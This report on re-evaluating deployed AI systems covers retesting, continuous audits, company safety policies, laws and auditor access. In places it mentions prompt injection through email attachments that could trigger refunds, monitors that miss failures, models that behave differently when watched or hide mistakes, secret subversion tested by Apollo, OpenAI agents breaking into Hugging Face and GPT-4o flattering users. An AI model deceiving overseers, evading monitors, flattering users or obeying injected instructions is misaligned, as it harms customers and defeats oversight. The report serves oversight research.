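The method is slow to detect a rise in failures after a long good period, because the score keeps falling during that period. After 2,000 tests at a 1% failure rate, it is typically around 0.002. If the failure rate then doubles, the score takes more than 2,000 further tests to reach 20. A common solution is never to let the score fall below 1. False alarms will then eventually happen, because the score has repeated chances to reach 20 by luck, so the retailer has to choose a threshold based on how many false alarms a year it can tolerate.

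### Which parts to repeat

All of this takes less work if the retailer repeats only the tests whose findings depended on what changed. Reynolds applies this rule to each inference in a safety argument, so a reviewer re-examines an inference only if the update changed its object, conditions or assumptions. Even when the model is new, a reviewer can often keep the task definitions, the rules for choosing test cases, the correct answers and the scoring method. But claims about the model's output need new evidence if the model has changed materially.

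Srivastava puts a similar idea into a table that lists which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how much. The size of the change determines what happens next.

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

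"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the system's existing permission to operate until a deadline, but not an expansion of its authority. Evidence with no listed dependencies gets a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a company can't avoid work by leaving the list blank.

Suppose software outside the retailer's assistant rejects any refund above £50, whatever the assistant requests. The evidence for this limit comes from testing that software, so it remains valid when the model changes. A new model does invalidate the evidence that the assistant politely declines excluded refunds, because that evidence depends critically on the model. Srivastava works through a similar made-up refund agent, in which a major model update invalidates one item of evidence but not the items that don't depend on the model.

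Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposed the table and says that nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. It is hard to apply mainly because someone has to decide whether a change is a patch or a major one. The retailer can judge its own edits, but it may not know how large a change its supplier has made. The table also doesn't account for how patches add up when each is too small to trigger a review, and Srivastava suggests that companies set a limit on the total.

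Here is what partial review would look like for the changes that the retailer's assistant went through, taking each by itself:

| Change since January | What to test again or for the first time | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model behind the identifier | All 3,000 conversations | The questions, the marking rules, and tests of software outside the model |
| New returns policy | Conversations about returns, with new correct answers | Results on customers' privacy |
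| Power to issue refunds | Attempts to obtain refunds by trickery, and the limit itself | Results on questions that don't involve payment |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Conversations on accounts with a long history | Results for new customers |
| Email with attachments | Hidden instructions in attachments | Results for web chat |
| Customers in Germany and Poland | New conversations in German and Polish | Results for English |
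| Misleading warranty answers now count as failures | Nothing new, if staff saved the transcripts | The January transcripts, marked again under the new rule |

If the retailer had reviewed each change as it came, most of the reviews would have been small. For example, if 600 of the 3,000 conversations concern returns, a new returns policy in March means rerunning only those 600. By December the changes overlap and a small review is no longer enough, because the new model means nearly every result has to be checked again. Regrading the January transcripts would only assess the old model, which no longer answers customers.

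Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Letting an assistant issue refunds may be safe while users can reach it only through web chat, and letting it read email attachments may be safe while it can't pay anyone. With both changes, a stranger could email a document containing hidden instructions to issue a refund. Reynolds's main argument is that two well-supported inferences don't automatically support a third that joins them. The same applies to two well-tested components, so a reviewer has to test the combination.

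Partial review also depends on someone correctly judging what a change can't have affected. Few people, for example, would have thought to retest for stereotype bias after training a model on code. A sensible precaution is to rerun a random sample of the tests whose results nobody expects to have changed. If 300 sampled tests all pass, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate across all such tests is 1%, so a sample of that size is enough to catch a badly mistaken judgement.

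Reynolds would vary the amount of retesting with the stakes, how much is known about the change, and how broad a claim the customer wants to make. If a supplier won't keep a version fixed or say what it has changed, the customer should claim less. In some cases, models are replaced so quickly that the planned use is impractical. After an unexplained change, a retailer could stop the assistant from issuing refunds until the tests have passed.

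### A European design for continuous assessment

In January 2026 ETSI, one of the EU's three officially recognised standards organisations, published the technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). It describes how a company can keep checking automatically that a system meets its requirements. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) said that traditional audits at a single point in time were "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing.

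The process has three stages. First, the company collects all the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards and its own policies. Next, it turns them into measurements by identifying the relevant qualities and risks, choosing metrics and thresholds, and setting up software to collect the evidence. Finally, the software repeatedly gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds, updates the system's status and follows up on problems.

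The retailer might require that the assistant never reveal a customer's personal details to someone else. The metric could be the share of sampled replies that contain another customer's name, address or order number, with any confirmed case counting as a breach. Software could check a sample every hour. An annex to the specification works through a similar example, which involves controlling leaks of personal information from an assistant that handles support tickets.

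A company can use the results to assess itself, have an independent body review the evidence, or seek certification. For certification, an accredited certifier maintains a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes based on the incoming data.

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, points out that the specification requires the people concerned to examine and approve the choice of metrics and thresholds before the cycle can start. They repeat this review only after a significant change to the system, its data or its requirements. When an outside body does the assessment, it must verify or formally accept those choices. The specification therefore automates the measurements but not the review of whether they are the right ones.

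The clauses Brown quotes support this conclusion, though it also suits his business, which sells independent audits. He also quotes a letter from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, which looked at AI use in a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds. Few had continuous monitoring, and many of their audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Brown reasonably infers that a company without the skills to carry out one audit can't design a system to audit continuously.

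### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and a company normally needs its permission before making a significant change to a device on the market. This rule suits devices that rarely change, but a company that retrains a model to improve it might have to apply again each time.

Congress gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. The company submits the plan together with its application for the device. According to the guidance, it has three parts:

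- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, covering the data, the retraining, the performance required and how users will find out
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control those risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without another application, provided each one passes the tests in the protocol. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover needs the FDA's permission in the usual way.

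The maker of a sepsis model might want to retrain it each year on a hospital's own patients. The plan for doing so might require an AUC of at least 0.80 on new patients, a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and no large drop in performance for any age group. A retrained version that meets all three requirements can go into use, but an AUC of 0.78 would rule it out. The maker also can't put a version for newborns into use if the FDA authorised the device only for adults.

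With the plan, most of the argument about which changes are acceptable happens before launch, when the regulator has the most leverage. The plan also avoids delaying good updates. The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification creates a legally new system that needs a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start do not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the European Commission has not yet addressed whether changes in a system that keeps learning count as foreseen if they stay within known limits but no one can predict them.

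This kind of plan works best when a system, such as a sepsis model, has one main job and a score that measures how well it does that job. Retraining a general-purpose model can change its answers on thousands of subjects, too many for a protocol to list. A customer can still use the idea for its own smaller changes. The retailer could agree in January that staff may reword the assistant's instructions whenever they like, as long as an automatic run of 500 test conversations shows no new failures. A new tool or a new language would need a proper review.

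### What automated checks leave out

ETSI's cycle and the FDA's plans both depend on a written definition of failure. An automated check will keep reporting success if the assistant starts failing in a way the definition doesn't cover.

Vadlamani and colleagues note that some regulations define fairness numerically, while much work on AI safety relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. The lack of numerical definitions is a large gap for safety monitoring. Even numerical definitions can conflict, as they did in the dispute the researchers recall over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often COMPAS wrongly labelled people as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were fair by a different measure, calibration across groups. A monitor built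 on either definition would have kept producing results that supported that side, so running it more often would not have resolved the dispute.

The monitor can also go wrong, and many monitors are language models that read other models' answers. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time in January and the retailer's monitor catches 90% of those failures, so it reports a rate of 0.9%. By June the assistant fails 2% of the time, but customers now write in three languages and the monitor catches only 45% of failures, so it still reports 0.9%. Brown argues that adding another automated system to check the first only raises the same question about the second, and that at some point an independent person has to examine the evidence.

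That person can test the monitor rather than simply trust it. Srivastava recommends independent tests of monitors. The retailer could slip 100 invented failures into the transcripts each quarter, in all three languages, and count how many the monitor flags. In the example, the drop from 90 to about 45 would be obvious.

Planted failures still only cover the kinds that someone has thought of. To find other kinds, people need to read real conversations without a checklist. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 3% chance if the problem affects one in 10,000. Reading will therefore mostly find common problems that nobody had defined as failures.

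If software reruns the old tests every week, reviewers can use the yearly review to do this reading, go through complaints, and check whether the list of failures is still right. Rerunning the 3,000 conversations every week would not have revealed the misleading warranty answers, because nobody was marking them as wrong until the complaint.

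## What do company policies and laws require after launch?

The appliance retailer can review its assistant whenever it likes, but frontier developers have less freedom because they have published policies on catastrophic risk, and the European Union and three American states have added legal duties. The rules differ on what should trigger a new review and how often to hold one, but nearly all of them let the developer decide whether a change is big enough to require one.

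### Anthropic's triggers and its calendar

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. At first it allowed three months between evaluations, and a year later it changed this to six. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, the company compared each model, new or existing, with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two developments would start another assessment:

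- The model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold. This measure multiplies the growth in computing power by the gain in training efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the effect of these improvements.

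The six-month rule could apply to a model whose weights had not changed, because techniques discovered after release counted toward it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced these triggers with a publication schedule. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

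An old model therefore stays in the reports for as long as Anthropic offers it to the public. Each report has to give evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't require rerunning an old model's tests and doesn't rule out using the results from launch. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A modest update to a released model doesn't meet this test, so Anthropic covers it in the next report. Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards consistent with the last report's description or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. If it loosened a filter the day after a report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later and published the next one six months after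 that, the public might not learn of the change for about seven months. Disclosure can also be much faster, as when Anthropic announced Fable 5's new filter upon restoring access to the model.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks. An outside review is required if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

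All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic can change the rules with its board's approval. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. The 2026 rewrite introduced a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

### A deadline missed by three days

Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own record in an October 2024 entry on its policy page, reporting that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic adds that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

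A three-day delay is trivial, and the explanation is plausible because a full evaluation takes a lot of work. But the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged that it posed minimal risk, and doubled the interval.

More importantly, the same entry reports that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a model's measured success rate. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

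The yearly third-party review is designed to check procedures, not the substance of the company's conclusions. It should catch a late report fairly easily, but it could miss weak tests behind a report filed on time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no interval for reviewing a released model. The test that OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1, a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, also applies to updates. For a model already in use, OpenAI gives two examples of what would count:

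- a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

If an update qualifies, OpenAI runs automated capability tests before deployment and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. The group can ask for deeper tests by experts or recommend new safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group also decides whether the framework applies when that is unclear.

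This is somewhat circular, because someone has to test an update to discover that its capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI also says that fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capabilities. A developer could release many small updates on this basis and run few tests on any of them. OpenAI does acknowledge that people may find better techniques later, and it treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. It promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" but gives no date.

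In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical", the level at which a model could create an unprecedented way of causing severe harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that GPT-6 Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, said that Astra had reached it and linked to the 2025 framework.

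Astra therefore seems to have reached the threshold before OpenAI published the new rules. OpenAI had said only that it *expected* to update them first, and it tightened its controls in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power.

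Under the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, intervals much like Anthropic's. The September 2025 version dropped these intervals. It provides for a risk assessment at a model's first external release and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. These repeat assessments end when Google retires the model or releases a more capable one, even though customers may keep using the older model.

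### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. The retailer's assistant is in neither group. The retailer mainly has to make sure its German and Polish customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change after release is substantial if the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a company that starts selling its hiring tool for deciding which employees to promote has changed the tool's purpose and needs a new assessment. The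 maker of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself, but an independent body must assess some other systems, such as many medical devices.

Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

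None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives a maker a reason to avoid significant design changes to an old system, even when they would make it safer.

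### Updating a Model Report

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are heaviest for providers of models with "systemic risk", who have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable.

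According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a signatory must revise this report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification has been "materially undermined", for example because the model has gained new tools or uses more computing power when it answers. If the company makes the change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the revision before customers get the new version. Each of a signatory's most capable models also needs an updated report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or a stronger model is due out in less than a month.

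OpenAI covers these rules in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to consider at least every six months whether its reports need updating. The risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include harmful manipulation. This risk is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the company's formal assessments again include a risk of this kind for its EU obligations.

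These rules mostly don't apply to customers who fine-tune a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers use nearly that much. But computing power is a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects safety, as the unsafe medical version of Llama suggests.

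### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have three further duties:

- They publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. If they make a material change to it, they publish the new version within 30 days.
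- The framework explains how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
- Every three months, they send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law lets a developer propose a different schedule if it is reasonable.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

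Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI each address SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not automatically violate California law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is nearly identical to California's law. Kwon and Casper note that New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents and requires large developers to register with the state, but lacks California's protections for employees who report risks. In both states the regulator receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to check them.

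Illinois has gone further on this point. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on the safety of frontier models. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

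The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what methods they should use, and companies don't have to publish the results. It also sets no interval between audits, so a company could hire an auditor once, in 2026, and claim to have kept its commitment. The accord may matter more as a draft for future legislation, because the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

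| Instrument | What starts a new review | Fixed interval | What the company must do again | Who checks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a much riskier internal one | 3 to 6 months | Risk Report on all public models, or an analysis of the one model | Chief executive and policy officer, with outside review in limited cases | No |
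| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | An update or new use that might cross a threshold | None | Automated capability tests, then safeguards if needed | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None | Risk assessment | The company | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | None, but monitoring is continuous | Conformity assessment | The provider or an independent body, and national authorities | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
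| EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | Grounds to believe that the safety justification no longer holds | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Model Report and the assessment behind it | AI Office | The Act is, but signing the Code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a substantially modified model | 1 year for the framework, 3 months for internal use | Transparency report, framework review, risk summary | State officials, from the company's own reports | Yes, since January 2026 |
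| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, with registration | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The calendar | 1 year | Independent audit | Outside auditor | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Not specified | None | Not specified | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No |

### Who decides that a change is material

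The terms "substantial", "significant" and "material" all require judgement, and the developer is the first to make it. A European authority can later decide that a change to a hiring tool was a substantial modification, but only if it learns about the change. In California, the developer both writes and applies the criteria.

This arrangement makes sense because a developer knows what it has changed and can test the new version before anyone else, and no regulator could approve every edit to a system's instructions. A numerical rule would be easier to enforce, but it can measure the wrong thing, as with the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tried numerical triggers and gave them up.

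The developer also has the most to lose from a review that delays a release. This can affect the result even when everyone acts in good faith. If it's unclear whether an update is material, and calling it material means missing a launch date, people will tend to find reasons why it isn't.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a developer counts an update as material if it raises the model's success rate on a dangerous task by at least five percentage points. The rate starts at 10%, and each monthly update adds three points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, none counts as material, even though the rate reaches 46% after a year. If it compares each update with the last version it reviewed, the second update is six points higher and triggers a review. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by using the last fully assessed model as its baseline.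 SB 53 leaves the choice of baseline to the developer.

Most of the company triggers also concern what a model can do. The restored instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts would not have set off a capability trigger, and the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users probably wouldn't have either. Company policies on catastrophic risk aren't meant to cover such failures, but a customer might easily assume they do.

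Publishing the criteria helps because outsiders can then point out updates that seem to meet them. A developer could also keep a dated list of the changes it judged too small to review, with a one-sentence explanation for each, and let an auditor examine a sample. None of the instruments in the table clearly requires such a list.

### Systems in use before any launch

Deciding when a review is due is even harder for a model that only the developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper examined how the EU, California, New York and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treated such models as of January 2026. They concluded that fixed criteria are ill-suited to systems that change continuously.

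A product for customers has version numbers and release dates, and customers complain when it changes without warning, but an internal system has no such pressure to stay the same. Staff can fine-tune it on the company's own code, connect it to other models, give it permission to start training runs, or copy it into several variants that develop separately. It may begin as an experiment and become something the company depends on without ever having a clear deployment date. It may also run with fewer safeguards than the public version, because developers often use models internally that comply with any request.

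Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Through February, staff fine-tune it daily and add new tools and uses. By March it may be able to do much more than in January, but if the company treated each step as immaterial, it has not had to make a new disclosure. The company still sends California its quarterly report on time, which is a summary the company writes itself.

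The laws also leave gaps in which internal systems they cover and what regulators learn about them:

- In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- Kwon and Casper read the EU's Act as covering most internal use, but they expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's procedures. The detailed Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market.
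- The proposed federal law would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. Its ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply would not apply to one that never left the company.

This analysis of legal texts doesn't measure how often internal systems change or how often a company has wrongly called a change immaterial. It also overstates the contrast between internal systems and released products, which can change without notice too, as the answers returned under GPT-4.1's name did. But a customer who saves old answers can detect such a change in a released product, whereas nobody outside the company can do this for an internal system.

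Developers have filled part of this gap voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. They include sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, but it may make that determination long after the model changed.

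## Why is it hard to audit an AI system after launch?

An auditor checking whether a developer was right to call a change immaterial needs records of the change, but the developer holds them and decides who may see them. By the time an auditor finds a problem, customers may already depend on the product.

### What practitioners told NIST

In April and May 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, which also draws on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

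| Category | What it asks | A difficulty specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answer keys to mark live outputs against |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
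| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Harm spread too thinly to show up in any single incident |

Some difficulties, such as cost, a shortage of experts and the lack of agreed standards, affect all six. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. The workshop participants did not settle how often to monitor, and they asked whether "continuous" monitoring is ever really continuous and whether dates or events should determine when it happens. The question of when it is safe to stop re-evaluating a model comes up in one of the papers.

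NIST AI 800-4 collects expert opinion, partly from notes of what people said. It shows what practitioners find hard, but not how often each difficulty has stopped an audit.

### Logs, internals and privacy

No single organisation can see all of a running system. An appliance retailer that uses a model to talk to customers, for example, has the transcripts of those conversations but can't see the model's weights or training data. The developer has the weights and training data but may not know what the retailer uses the model for. An outside auditor starts without the transcripts, the weights or the training data.

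An auditor's access limits which claims she can check. She can send dangerous requests to a public product and measure how often it refuses them. But she needs the training records to find out whether training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

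Conversation logs are also hard to share because they contain names, health details and company secrets, and the law may forbid a company to share them without consent. Removing the names isn't always enough, since the time and details of a conversation can identify the person. A developer can instead release summaries that each cover many conversations, but these lose detail. For example, a summary might list only topics that came up in at least 1,000 conversations. If the retailer's assistant revealed other people's addresses to 40 German customers, that summary would not show it.

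The best remedy so far is to have the auditor examine the records where they are kept. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise material too sensitive even for them to read. This second option seems weaker because the auditor would have to trust the summary, and possibly a model made by the company under audit.

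OpenAI tried giving on-site access to one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers saw internal code and documentation, and found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

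OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The arrangement worked fairly well for the auditors, but readers couldn't judge how much was missing.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how far they can trust a particular audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

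| Level | What the auditor does | What an outsider can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system had the stated properties at the time, if the company's information was accurate | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's practices broadly match its claims, with less taken on trust | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
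| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and procedures | The claims hold up with little reliance on the company's word, but serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | The company is not misleading the auditor about anything important | No |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. A conclusion at any level can also become outdated. Under the proposal, each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

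Many people co-wrote the proposal, including some from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would gain from more of it. The levels are still useful to customers, who can ask which level applies when a developer advertises an "independent audit".

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four evaluators. An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who works inside the company with some of its internal models and records.

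The terms vary widely. Mowshowitz quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds others.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports |
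| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, its transcripts and its monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and researchers | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
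| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined further | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit because it starts from four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot's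 terms.

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, and Mowshowitz thinks this could make other staff more reluctant to speak.

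All three researchers have criticised the new terms. They may hold a grievance, but they also know how outside evaluations work, since one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and that hiring them for a single job isn't enough.

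In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says they have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

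Six people who spend four months on four claims will probably learn more than they would from looking around the company without a specific assignment. They also have much better access than METR had in its ten business days with Fable 5.1. But OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed, and the critics are right that the terms fall short of employee-like access. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For instance, nobody in the programme is assigned to check whether OpenAI was right to treat an update as too small to review.

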